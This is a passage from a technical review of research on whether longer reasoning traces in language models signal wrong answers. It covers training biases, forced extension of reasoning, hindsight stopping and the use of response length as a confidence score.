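| Right, 10,000 tokens | +1 | +1 |
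| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −10 | −1 |
| Wrong, 10,000 tokens | −1 | −1 |

If one wrong response is ten times as long as another, GRPO gives both the same total penalty but spreads it over each response's tokens, so training discourages each token of the long one only a tenth as strongly. If both responses are right, training reinforces each token of the short one ten times as strongly. Over many rounds, this could make right answers shorter and wrong answers longer, even if length had no other connection with error.

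A variant called Dr. GRPO removes the bias by using the same divisor for every response, as in the last column. Devic and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH with each formula and measured the AUROC of length on ten other sets of questions. The average AUROC was 0.558 before training, 0.585 after GRPO and 0.591 after Dr. GRPO. Length became slightly more informative with both formulas, so the pattern can develop without the bias.

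The bias may still make the pattern more extreme. On TriviaQA, wrong responses averaged 2,846 characters after GRPO and right ones 795. After Dr. GRPO, the averages were 1,314 and 1,003. The medians were much closer together under both formulas (836 and 631 after GRPO, 1,093 and 921 after Dr. GRPO). GRPO seems to have produced a minority of extremely long wrong responses, which raise the average a lot but barely affect AUROC. The experiment used one model and found only small changes in AUROC, so it can't show how much the bias contributes in models with far more training.

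Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the model behind the 72% figure, provides further evidence because its training weighted every token equally instead of dividing by response length. Its responses still grew from about 4,000 to 14,000 tokens in 100 training steps. However, its reward was lower for long correct answers than for short ones. This could also have produced a length gap between right and wrong answers to the same question, by shortening the right ones.

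Models trained by imitation could also have the bias. OpenThinker2 and DeepSeek's distilled models learned from traces written by R1, which DeepSeek had trained with GRPO, so they could have copied any bias R1 had acquired.

### Words that mark a branching point

Devic and colleagues favour an explanation based on the content of the long traces. At some points in a trace, one next token is almost certain, while at others entropy is high and many tokens are plausible. Words such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps", which researchers call forking tokens, tend to appear at these uncertain points, where the trace could go in several directions.

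For each of ten datasets, Devic and colleagues identified the 50 tokens with the highest average entropy and counted them in every trace. They then computed the Spearman correlation between these counts and trace length, which is 1 when two measures put the traces in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation across the datasets was above 0.8 for both reasoning models they tested, OpenThinker2 and Skywork-OR1. The counts also predicted errors about as well as length did.

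On this account, a trace grows long because it passes through many points where the model's next step is uncertain, and such traces are more likely to end in a wrong answer. But a longer text contains more of almost any common word, so some of the correlation is automatic. The correlation was much lower for Qwen2.5-Instruct, which has no reasoning training, and this suggests that length alone doesn't explain all of it. All the models in the study derive from Qwen. The counts also don't show whether the uncertainty leads to the error or follows from an earlier mistake.

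*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) found that, on one set of visual puzzles, wrong reasoning traces had 0.43 more hedging expressions, such as "wait" and "hmm", per 1,000 characters than right ones, after adjusting for trace length, model and puzzle. On a second task, which tested reasoning about relations, wrong traces instead contained more repeated phrases. Length therefore doesn't capture every difference between right and wrong traces, and the remaining differences vary with the task.

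### People and models on the same puzzles

Wang mainly wanted to know whether people show the same pattern. The visual puzzles come from H-ARC, a record of 4,091 human attempts at 400 problems in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. Wang compared the time people took with the length of traces from six open-weight reasoning models. Puzzles that took people longer tended to produce longer traces, but the correlations were weak (0.16 to 0.30).

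On the same puzzle, successful human attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed ones, whereas the models' failed traces were about 26% longer than their successful ones.

Differences in puzzle difficulty also hid the link between time and success in the human data. On any given puzzle, the people who succeeded had usually worked longer than those who failed. But easy puzzles were quick and usually solved, so across all the puzzles together, right and wrong attempts took almost the same time.

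One possible explanation is that people tend to give up sooner on the puzzles they fail, while models continue. Records of people's actions on the grid partly support this. Among failed attempts, the quickest quarter had a median of 16 edits and the slowest quarter 79, so some people stopped early and others worked hard but still failed. Wang suggests that a person weighs the value of solving the puzzle against the time and effort it would take. A model may continue because its training favoured features of longer responses, whether or not those features make a right answer more likely.

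The model results in this comparison are weaker evidence than the experiments with repeated sampling. Each model gave only one answer per puzzle, so the comparison is between different models on the same puzzle. Wang adjusted for each model's typical length, but a puzzle that is unusually hard for one model could still make that model's trace both longer and wrong. The models also failed most of these puzzles. DeepSeek-R1 got 237 of its 298 scored answers wrong, and QwQ-32B got 380 of 400 wrong.

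The contrast was similar on INTUIT, a set of short physical and social scenarios, but less certain because the human difference could have been due to chance. On Cortes, the relational reasoning task, however, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed the two groups separately. A joint analysis of the shared questions reversed the result for the models, but each model had made only five to eight errors, too few to show which result is right.

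## Testing whether longer reasoning causes errors

When wrong answers to a question are longer than right ones, the error may have caused the extra length. A model that makes an early mistake can get stuck and keep trying, like the response that got one remainder wrong and kept searching up to 353. Stopping that response sooner would not have corrected the remainder.

*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares the shortest, the longest and a random reasoning trace for each question, excluding traces that never finished. On mathematics tests, choosing the shortest trace raised average accuracy by 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points over a random choice, and choosing the longest lowered it by 5.4 to 18.8 points. These results are a good reason to prefer the shorter of two answers to the same question, but they don't show that longer reasoning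 causes errors, because the study didn't change the length of any trace.

### The same plan at different lengths

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tried to exclude stuck attempts from the comparison. They sampled many responses to each question from 25 models and paired a short response with one at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan. A language model judged whether the plans matched from traces with the numbers hidden.

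With the plan held fixed, length made almost no difference to accuracy for most reasoning models. Across 13 models on MATH-500, longer responses were 0.5 points less accurate, with a 95% interval from 1.0 points less to no difference. DeepSeek's distilled models were an exception, as their longer responses were 1.9 points more accurate. Before responses were matched by plan, length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.252 for one version of Qwen3-4B, though differences in question difficulty may explain some of that.

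The matching also limits how far the result applies. If a model drops its approach halfway and tries two others, its trace no longer has the same plan as a short, direct one, so the pair is likely to drop out of the sample. The experiment therefore shows that spelling out the same reasoning at greater length does little harm, but it provides much weaker evidence about traces in which the model changes approach.

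Wang and Reid also varied length directly by giving six models a ready-made trace and asking for the answer. Padding a concise trace to about 119 words with fluent text that contained no reasoning changed accuracy by −2.5 to +4.9 points. Models scored 2 to 25 points higher with traces of about 139 words that spelled out the reasoning than with the padded ones. Extra tokens alone therefore had little effect on accuracy, at least in traces far shorter than those that models write for competition problems.

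### Forcing a trace to continue

A more drastic intervention is to stop the model from finishing its reasoning. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) did this by replacing the marker that ends the trace with the word "Wait" each time the model generated it, then letting the model continue. They varied the number of replacements and tested three models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, the largest with 8 billion parameters, on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024.

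Accuracy rose at first and then fell in every combination of model and test. For the smallest model on GSM8K:

| Average trace | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 385 tokens (no forcing) | 82.2% |
| 1,100 tokens | 87.3% |
| 15,980 tokens | 70.3% |

On MATH-500, the same model's accuracy rose by 1.5 points when its average trace grew from 2,657 to 4,983 tokens. At 16,109 tokens, its accuracy had fallen to 78.3%, compared with 83.2% without forcing.

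Ghosal and colleagues lengthened the responses to every question, including responses that were about to end in a right answer, so stuck attempts can't explain these results. This is evidence of cause and effect, but the cause tested was repeatedly telling the model to "Wait", which differs from natural length in at least two ways. The word suggests that something is wrong with the answer so far, and a model that has just solved a grade-school problem has nothing useful left to do with another 15,000 tokens. A naturally long trace on a hard problem may differ in both respects.

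Ghosal and colleagues explain the rise and fall by the spread of the model's answers. Suppose that answers lie on a line and follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², and that the reward for an answer is another bell curve, centred on the right answer at *μ*ᵣ with variance *σ*ᵣ². The average reward is then

*R* = 1/√(2π(*σ*ᵣ² + *σ*²)) × exp(−(*μ*ᵣ − *μ*)² / (2(*σ*ᵣ² + *σ*²)))

If the model's typical answer is off target, some spread helps, because a few answers now land near the right one. Too much spread scatters them everywhere. With *σ*ᵣ² = 1 and a typical answer 3 units off target, the formula gives:

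| Variance of answers | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 |
| 8 | 0.081 |
| 99 | 0.038 |

The reward peaks when *σ*ᵣ² + *σ*² equals the squared distance from the target, which is 9 here. When the typical answer is on target, any extra spread lowers the reward.

To check this, Ghosal and colleagues sampled several answers after each "Wait" and measured their entropy, which is higher when the answers disagree more. On GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the average trace grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens, so forced extension does make the answers less consistent. Their further conclusion that the early gains are "largely an illusion" is harder to accept. More answers were right, with accuracy rising from 82.2% to 87.3%, and the same gain would appear if the model used the first "Wait" to correct arithmetic mistakes. The rise in entropy doesn't rule out that explanation.

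Splitting the same number of tokens across separate attempts worked better than forced extension. With about 16,000 tokens per GSM8K question, taking the most common answer from several independent traces raised the smallest model's accuracy by 10.1 points, whereas forced extension lowered it by 11.8.

### Asking for more reasoning

A gentler method is to ask the model to reason for longer but let it stop on its own. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) did this with nine models in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. Inverse scaling here means that accuracy falls as the model uses more reasoning tokens.

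Gema and colleagues built tasks in which they expected longer reasoning to cause errors. In one, they tell the model that it has an apple and an orange, add that a friend's riddle gives a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious and a navel, and ask how many fruits there are. The answer is 2. Other versions insert snippets of Python code instead of probabilities, with up to five distractors per question. The other tasks are to predict students' grades from their habits and to solve logic-grid puzzles (who lives where, given a list of clues).

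Gema and colleagues varied length in two ways. In the controlled set-up, they requested a budget by giving Claude and the open-weight models a number of tokens and a phrase such as "think harder", and by running OpenAI's models at low, medium or high effort. Each point on their graph shows the average accuracy and average length of all responses under one budget. In the natural set-up, they requested no budget and ranked the responses to each question by length, as Su and colleagues had done, but with five responses per question.

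| Model and distractors | Requested budget rises | Natural length rises |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, numbers | near 100% to about 85–90% | similar fall |
| DeepSeek-R1, five numerical distractors | no such fall | 70% to 30% |
| OpenAI o3, numbers | roughly stable | weak fall |
| Claude Opus 4, Python code | near 100% to about 80% | smaller fall |
| OpenAI o3, Python code | rises | mixed |

Responses under one budget still differ in length. A model that has difficulty with a question may both write more and answer wrongly, so the graph could reflect that difficulty rather than an effect of length.

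This objection doesn't work against the controlled set-up. Suppose that 10 questions in 100 confuse a model. Whatever the budget, it gets these wrong and writes three times as much on them as on the other 90, which it gets right. If it writes 1,000 tokens on each of the other questions with a small budget and 4,000 with a large one, the average length rises from 1,200 tokens to 4,800, but accuracy stays at 90%. The long responses within each budget are all wrong, but this doesn't affect the comparison between budgets. If accuracy falls when the budget increases, the larger budget must itself have led to more errors.

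The objection does hold against the natural set-up, however, because ranking responses by length puts the confused ones at the long end. This seems to affect the results. R1's fall from 70% to 30% appeared only under natural ranking, and the decline on the logic puzzles was stronger and more consistent there than with requested budgets. Gema and colleagues suggest instead that a requested budget may make models more careful about undirected exploration. The requests may also have changed length too little, since the correlation between requested and actual length was modest.

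Even the controlled set-up measures the effect of asking for more reasoning, and that request may do more than add tokens. Telling a model to think harder about how many fruits there are could suggest that the question is a trick. The traces partly support this reading, since models often considered the simple answer and then went back to the distractors. In another variant, Gema and colleagues worded trivial questions like famous puzzles, for example by giving the odds that two people in a room share a birthday and then asking how many rooms there are. Models recognised the puzzle and tried to apply its solution. Adding irrelevant sentences, which made the puzzle harder to recognise, tended to raise accuracy.

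In the grades task, study hours predicted the real grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As the reasoning budget grew, Claude Opus 4's predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, which made them less accurate. This shift mostly disappeared when the prompt included 8 or 16 students with their actual grades.

Accuracy did not fall with more reasoning on four ordinary arithmetic tests, including GSM8K, where Ghosal and colleagues had seen a steep drop. The two studies used different models and different ways of lengthening the reasoning. Here the models were asked for more reasoning, so they could still stop when they were done. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports declines on questions that depend on knowledge, where further reasoning can't supply a fact the model lacks. Harm from longer reasoning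 therefore seems to depend a lot on the task and on the method used to lengthen the reasoning.

### Errors that build up over steps

There is a simple mathematical reason why more steps might cause more errors. If every step has some chance of going wrong and one wrong step ruins the answer, each added step is another risk. But splitting a task also makes each step easier. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, combine the two effects in a model of arithmetic problems with *T* additions, solved in *N* steps. The accuracy in *When More Is Less* is

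*A*(*N*) = *α* × [(1 − *σ*)(1 − *E*)]ᴺ

Here *σ* is the chance of setting up a step wrongly, for example by copying the wrong numbers, *E* is the chance of getting the step's answer wrong, and *α* is a constant that doesn't depend on *N*. In the simplest version, *σ* = *T*/*C*, where *C* is another constant, and *E* = *T*/(*NM*), where *M* is the model's capability. Longer problems are therefore harder to keep track of, and a step is easier when it contains fewer additions or when *M* is greater.

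Take 24 additions, with *M* = 40, *C* = 1,200 and *α* = 1. The chance of a set-up error is then 2% at every step:

| Steps | Additions per step | Error in a step's answer | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 60% | 39.2% |
| 2 | 12 | 30% | 47.1% |
| 3 | 8 | 20% | 48.2% |
| 6 | 4 | 10% | 47.1% |
| 12 | 2 | 5% | 42.4% |
| 24 | 1 | 2.5% | 33.5% |

For three steps, the calculation is (0.98 × 0.80)³ = 0.482. Going from one step to three helps because each answer becomes much easier. Beyond three steps, the answers get only slightly easier, and each added step carries the same 2% risk.

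Setting the derivative of *A* to zero gives the best number of steps:

*N*\* = *TZ* / (*M*(*Z* + 1)), with *Z* = W₋₁(−(1 − *T*/*C*)/e)

W₋₁ is the lower branch of the Lambert W function, which solves *we*ʷ = *x* for *w*. In the example, *N*\* is about 3.4. It rises to about 5 if the problem has 48 additions and falls to about 1.7 if *M* doubles. As Wu and colleagues write, the best length increases with difficulty and decreases with capability.

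To test whether longer reasoning causes errors, researchers trained small GPT-2 models on addition problems with solutions of different lengths. At test time, they controlled the solution length with a token that set the number of additions per step. On problems with 24 additions, accuracy was 96% with 5 steps, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. This is a clean intervention on length, though the task is very simple.

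The evidence from ordinary language models is weaker. When Wu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models on hard MATH questions, the number of steps with the highest accuracy fell from 14 for the model with 1.5 billion parameters to 4 for the one with 72 billion. They used 30 questions per model and 60 solutions per question. With so few questions, some lengths will score highest by chance, which exaggerates the advantage of the best length over the longest.

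In other theories, extra steps can do less harm. In *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026), the error carried over from earlier steps can stay bounded, grow linearly or grow exponentially, depending on how strongly each step magnifies earlier mistakes. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) treats reasoning as a series of smaller choices. Splitting the task lowers accuracy if each choice has too few options. Otherwise, accuracy is highest at a particular depth.

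The Wu model also leaves out checking earlier steps, which reasoning models do constantly. Each step in the model does part of the work, and none can correct an earlier one. The model therefore describes reasonably well a solution split into too many small steps, but it poorly describes a trace that continues after it already contains the answer.

### Right answers later abandoned

Some traces continue past a right answer and end with a wrong one. *ThinkBrake* (Song, Oh and colleagues, 2025) includes a trace for a problem that asks how many values can be obtained by placing brackets in 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 + 1. The model correctly finds that only four values are possible (144, 126, 122 and 121), but then decides to check all 14 ways of placing the brackets and answers 14.

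To find out how often this happens, researchers cut a reasoning trace at many points and make the model give a forced answer, which is an answer based on what it has written so far. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut before the first line and at every line break, adding a sentence at each cut to say that the answer was now clear. They then looked for the earliest cut that gave a right answer. Stopping there is a hindsight stop, because finding that point requires the answer key.

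| Model and test | Full trace | Hindsight stop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 55.8% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 58.3% | 91.7% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 64.4% | 84.7% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 38.9% | 72.2% |

GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. On AIME 2025, the hindsight stop for Qwen3 came after an average of 30 steps, compared with 373 for its full traces. Caldarella and colleagues also tested five models that reason about images on six benchmarks and found an average gain of nearly 10 points. They used another language model to identify the errors that had led those traces away from the right answer. It classified most as faulty logic or misreadings of the image, and few as arithmetic errors.

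Song and colleagues got a similar result by cutting reasoning traces from Qwen3-4B-Thinking at every sentence boundary. On mathematics and tool-use tests, stopping at the best point raised average accuracy by 8% and reduced reasoning tokens by 72%. In 61% of the failures on AIME problems, stopping at some earlier point would have given the right answer.

### Luck in a hindsight stop

These figures overstate how often a model finds the right answer and then loses it. A full trace is scored on one answer, while a hindsight stop is scored on an answer at every cut and counts the question as solved if any of them is right. Some will be right by luck, especially when there are only four options.

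Suppose a model knows the answers to 41% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest at random. If we count a question as solved when any of its guesses is right, the score climbs quickly:

| Independent guesses per question | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% |
| 2 | 66.8% |
| 3 | 75.1% |
| 4 | 81.3% |

This imaginary model never works out an answer and then abandons it, yet with three or four guesses it matches Qwen3's rise on GPQA from 55.8% to 77.9%. Qwen3's traces on GPQA averaged about 125 steps, each with its own forced answer. Neighbouring forced answers are usually the same, so they are worth far fewer than 125 independent guesses, but they could still be worth three or four. The published figures therefore don't rule out luck as the explanation for most of the GPQA gain.

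Caldarella and colleagues compare answer formats to argue against luck as the cause of lost answers. On the image benchmarks, the model lost a right answer on 24% of free-form questions and 11% of multiple-choice ones. They say that if random fluctuation were the cause, the multiple-choice rate should be at least as high. But a question counts as lost only if the final answer is wrong, and the gaps were largest on the harder benchmarks, where more final answers were wrong. Because the two formats used different questions with different error rates, comparing them can't show how much of the 11% was luck.

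AIME is better evidence, because its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Even if Qwen3 had made 370 independent random guesses per problem, only about 31% of its wrong traces would have included the right answer, but about 80% did. Random guessing alone doesn't explain this, although a model that has narrowed a problem down to a few candidates can still hit the right one by chance. Qwen3 also got 25% of the problems right with no reasoning, so some early answers may have come from memory. The sample is small, with only 30 problems.

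One way to measure the luck would be to run the same search for a wrong answer. For questions on which the model finally chose option B when the right answer was C, researchers could compare how often C appeared among the forced answers with how often A or D did. If C appeared no more often than A or D, the model was probably just wavering. A stricter definition would also help, such as requiring the right answer to appear at several cuts in a row before counting it as found.

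Luck aside, a hindsight stop uses the answer key to keep every right answer that a model would lose by continuing, as well as every one that it would gain. For example, if 60 of 100 traces give a right forced answer at the halfway point, and by the end 5 of those have gone wrong and 15 others have come right, the final score is 70. A hindsight stop that chose between the two points for each trace would score 75. Anyone without the answer key has to stop all 100 at the same point, which would score 60 at halfway, or find some sign that distinguishes the 5 from the 15.

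Stopping rules that work without the answer key have achieved little of the potential gain. Caldarella and colleagues tried stopping the image models once the forced answer had stayed the same for five steps in a row. This roughly halved the length but lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. The share of questions on which a model reached the right answer but ended with a wrong one rose from 10.1% to 18.4%, presumably because some traces would have returned to the right answer if they had continued.

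Song and colleagues propose a rule that stops a trace when the end marker becomes nearly as probable as the most likely next word. With Qwen3-4B-Thinking, for which stopping points chosen in hindsight had looked promising, the rule cut reasoning tokens by 26.5% across six mathematics and science tests, but average accuracy fell from 83.7% to 79.7%. Nearly all of the loss was on AIME. For the larger Qwen3 models, accuracy stayed about the same and the savings were smaller.

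## Using length as a confidence score

Measuring the length of a finished response, unlike choosing a stopping point in hindsight, doesn't require knowing the correct answer. If longer responses are more often wrong, a person or another program can sort responses by length and check the longest first.

### Ranking finished responses

An operator collects responses from one model, at one setting, on one kind of task, sets aside any that reached the cutoff, and sorts the rest from shortest to longest. The operator then accepts the shorter responses and checks or retries the longer ones, choosing the dividing line based on how many checks they can run. The sorted responses have all finished on their own, so sorting can't cause a false stop.

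In the invented table of 1,000 finished responses, 200 are wrong. Checking the longest 200 responses would find 78 errors, whereas checking 200 at random would find about 40. Correcting every error found would raise accuracy from 80% to 87.8%, compared with about 84% for random checks. An operator who can't check anything could instead withhold the longest 400 responses. The other 600 would be 87.7% accurate, but 274 of the withheld responses would be right.

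Responses can be sorted by length without knowing the correct answers, but those answers are needed to estimate how many errors remain among the accepted responses, so it makes sense to grade a random sample of them.

Retrying with the same model may change little. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested three open-weight models on 150 competition problems. For each model and problem, they took the most common of 16 answers and replaced it only if enough of eight further attempts agreed on a different answer. If *R* answers out of *N* change from wrong to right and *D* change from right to wrong, accuracy changes by (*R* − *D*)/*N*.

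When six of the eight had to agree, further reasoning by the same model changed very few answers. Having the model write programs and then running them corrected 2.59 answers per 100 and made no correct answers wrong. When only five had to agree, using programs corrected 2.81 answers per 100 but made 0.67 per 100 wrong. These retries came after a vote among 16 answers, which probably leaves fewer errors to correct than a single long response would.

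### Adding length to stated confidence

An operator can also ask the model how confident it is, for example on a scale from 0 to 100. Confidence and length are in different units, so the usual way to combine them is to standardise each one first, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

score = (confidence − mean confidence) ÷ SD of confidence − (length − mean length) ÷ SD of length

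The second term has a minus sign because a long response deserves less trust. Suppose stated confidence has a mean of 85 and a standard deviation of 10, and length has a mean of 6,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 4,000:

| Response | Stated confidence | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 12,000 | 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5 |
| B | 85 | 2,000 | 0 + 1.0 = 1.0 |
| C | 75 | 4,000 | −1.0 + 0.5 = −0.5 |

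Stated confidence alone would put A first. The combined score puts B first and ranks A level with C.

Devic and colleagues tested this sum on six reasoning models, four with 32 billion parameters and two with 7 billion, all derived from Qwen2.5. They used ten datasets and three prompts. One prompt asked for a phrase such as "Highly likely", another for a number, and the third for the model's five best guesses with a confidence for each. Averaging their AUROC results for the 32-billion-parameter models over all datasets and prompts gives:

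| Model | Stated confidence | Length | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct (no reasoning training) | 0.685 | 0.601 | 0.684 |
| iw-SFT | 0.725 | 0.732 | 0.762 |
| OpenThinker2 | 0.723 | 0.745 | 0.772 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0.726 | 0.715 | 0.756 |
| R1-Distill | 0.698 | 0.672 | 0.731 |

For each of the four reasoning models, the AUROC of response length was within 0.03 of the AUROC of stated confidence. The sum of length and stated confidence did better than either alone in 110 of the 120 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. Length was equally informative when the prompt didn't mention confidence, so it can serve as a confidence score without changing the prompt.

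The sum works because length and stated confidence overlap only partly as signals. Among OpenThinker2's responses with the same stated confidence, the longer ones were more often wrong. Stated confidence is also coarse. When prompted for any whole number from 0 to 100, Skywork-OR1 gave only multiples of 5, very often 85 or 95. Length can separate the many responses that share the same value.

Adding a weak signal to a stronger one at equal weight can also predict correctness less well than the stronger signal alone. In FolkTexts, one of the ten datasets, the task is to predict whether a person described in US census data earns more than a certain amount, which further reasoning can't settle. With the numerical prompt on this dataset, Skywork-OR1's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.728, its response length 0.564, and their sum 0.691.

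Length was again a weaker confidence score on hard questions. On SuperGPQA, it scored between 0.55 and 0.64 for the four larger reasoning models, compared with 0.72 to 0.85 on TriviaQA.

The set-up may have made length look slightly better than it is as a confidence score. Devic and colleagues limited output to 4,096 tokens, and any truncated responses that were marked wrong would have raised length's AUROC. They also used a language model to grade answers. Santilli, Golinski and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that a grader and a confidence signal can share biases other than length. For instance, a grader that responds to writing style could make stated confidence look more accurate than it is.

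### Answer format and transfer between tasks

Length can be a much better confidence score than this on mathematics. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) collected 74,944 responses from eight open-weight models, with eight responses per model to each of 1,171 problems from five benchmarks. The eight models include Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B twice each, once with thinking mode on and once with it off. Software graded the answers by exact match.

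On open-ended mathematics, the AUROC of length was between 0.757 and 0.965. On multiple-choice questions, it was lower, between 0.521 and 0.798. Devic and colleagues mostly used multiple-choice questions, and their averages fall within the multiple-choice range, although some of their results on single datasets are slightly above it.

The two studies seem to disagree about the effect of reasoning training. Devic and colleagues concluded that length becomes informative only after such training, but Althoubi found no advantage for reasoning models on MATH-500. Reasoning models had an average AUROC of 0.872, compared with 0.878 for the other models. The highest value, 0.929, came from Gemma-3-27B, which has had no reasoning training. Before running the analysis, Althoubi had written down a prediction that reasoning models would have the advantage.

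Answer format explains much of the disagreement. Any model has to write out its working on a competition problem, and harder problems require more of it. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B averaged 1,200 tokens on MATH-500 and 5,005 on the harder AIME problems. On a multiple-choice question, a model without reasoning training can pick a letter after a short explanation, so its response length can vary less. Turning thinking on raised Qwen3-8B's average on MMLU-Pro from 1,136 tokens to 4,896. Reasoning training should therefore improve length as a signal most on questions that a model would otherwise answer briefly.

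Listing the options can't be the whole explanation, because two of Devic and colleagues' datasets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, ask for short free-form answers. On TriviaQA, with the prompt that asked for a phrase, length scored 0.608 before reasoning training and between 0.751 and 0.851 after it. The score probably depends on how much working a question leads the model to produce, which the question's format roughly indicates.

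Truncation may account for some of the highest values on mathematics. On AMC, the set of competition problems where length reached 0.965, Olmo-3-Think-32B got 5.7% of its responses wrong, and 2.6% of its responses hit the limit of 32,768 tokens. Truncated responses could therefore make up almost half of its errors. Truncation can't explain Gemma-3-27B's result on MATH-500, where fewer than 0.1% of its responses were truncated.

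A good result for length on one benchmark does not reliably carry over to others. The AUROC of length was between 0.079 and 0.220 lower on the other four benchmarks pooled than on MATH-500, depending on the model. Althoubi compared length with three other signals, including agreement, the share of a model's samples that give the same answer. Length had the largest drop in six of the eight models and was within 0.003 of the largest in the other two. Pooling may account for some of this drop. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B averaged 16,058 tokens on AIME and 4,896 on MMLU-Pro, so an ordinary AIME response would rank as more doubtful than almost any MMLU-Pro response. Standardising length separately for each task would avoid this.

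Fixed thresholds transfer between models less well than rankings. Althoubi also trained a classifier to combine six signals, including length, into a probability that a response is correct. When trained on Gemma-3 and applied to Olmo-3, it still ranked responses well, with an AUROC of 0.837. But its probabilities were off by 0.343 on average, compared with 0.097 for a classifier trained on Olmo-3. An operator who accepts every response with a probability above 90% would need to reset that threshold for each model.

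### The ceiling from lucky guesses

Multiple-choice tests also limit how well any confidence signal can do, because some right answers are lucky guesses. A signal taken from the model's output cannot separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones.

Althoubi works out the limit for a model that either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the options. Let *a* be its accuracy, *c* the chance of guessing right, and *K* the share of questions it knows. Accuracy is then what it knows plus its lucky guesses:

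*a* = *K* + (1 − *K*)*c*, so *K* = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

At best, a signal ranks every known answer above every wrong one, but a lucky guess beats a wrong answer only half the time. The ceiling is therefore the share of right answers that the model knew, plus half the share that it guessed:

ceiling = *K*/*a* + ½ × (1 − *K*)*c*/*a*

Gemma-3-12B had an accuracy of 0.386 on GPQA-Diamond, a four-option version of GPQA, once Althoubi had excluded responses that matched none of the options. With *c* = 0.25, *K* is 0.136/0.75, or about 0.181. Out of 10,000 such questions, the model would know 1,813 and guess on 8,187. About 2,047 of the guesses would be lucky, making 3,860 right answers in all:

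ceiling = (1,813 + ½ × 2,047) / 3,860 = 0.735

The agreement among Gemma's eight answers had an AUROC of 0.605 on this test. This is a weak result, though less weak when compared with a maximum of 0.735 instead of 1.

The ceiling has little effect when accuracy is high or there are many options. For Qwen3-8B with thinking on, the ceiling is 0.902 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.989 on the ten-option MMLU-Pro. Lucky guesses therefore explain only part of the gap between mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

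The formula also depends on its assumption about guessing. Althoubi points out that a model that can narrow the options to two, but no further, has a lower ceiling than the formula gives. But if a model tends to choose a particular wrong option, it does worse than chance on that question, so fewer of its right answers are lucky and its ceiling is higher. A model that knew 38.6% of the answers and chose such an option on all the rest would have no lucky guesses, and its ceiling would be 1.

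### Choosing the shortest of several answers

The rankings so far compare answers to different questions, where length helps predict errors partly because harder questions tend to produce both longer answers and more mistakes. Difficulty can't help in choosing among several answers to the same question, because it is the same for all of them. The earlier comparisons of answers to the same question suggest that shorter ones are still more likely to be correct, at least in mathematics.

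In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid and colleagues turned this into a method. The method starts *k* attempts at once and stops them all once the first *m* finish reasoning. It returns the most common answer among those *m*, and settles ties by choosing the answer with the shortest trace. They compared it with an ordinary majority vote over all *k* attempts, with *k* up to 10, on three mathematics competitions of 30 problems each.

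Taking the shortest answer beat the majority vote when there were few attempts, but with more attempts the majority vote was more accurate for three of the four models. A vote among the three shortest answers beat the full vote for nearly all models and numbers of attempts. With about 100,000 tokens per problem, it was about 4 points more accurate for DeepSeek-R1. It also took up to a third less time, because the longest traces didn't have to finish. The size of these gains is uncertain because there were only 90 problems.

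The advantage was smaller on GPQA-Diamond. Picking the shortest answer instead of a random one raised accuracy by 1.0 to 4.0 points for three models and lowered it by 0.4 for DeepSeek-R1. Hassid and colleagues sorted the questions into three equal groups by each model's success rate. In the easiest group, the models made no errors at all. The table gives average trace lengths in thousands of tokens for the other two:

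| Model | Medium, right | Medium, wrong | Hard, right | Hard, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron 49B | 6.2 | 7.8 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| R1-Distill 32B | 6.4 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| QwQ 32B | 8.9 | 13.0 | 11.1 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.9 | 16.0 | 17.9 | 17.9 |

On the hard questions, right answers were as long as wrong ones or slightly longer. Lucky guesses would produce this pattern, since the length of a guessed answer shouldn't depend on whether it happens to be right. In the hard groups from the mathematics competitions, where guesses are rarely right, right answers were still shorter than wrong ones for all four models.

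### Weighting votes by length

A vote can give long answers less weight instead of discarding them. Althoubi compared seven kinds of weighted vote with a plain majority vote over eight answers. Six used a single signal each, one of them length, and the seventh used the trained combination. Across eight models and five benchmarks, none of the 280 comparisons showed a significant improvement after correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, five fell below the 5% threshold, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance.

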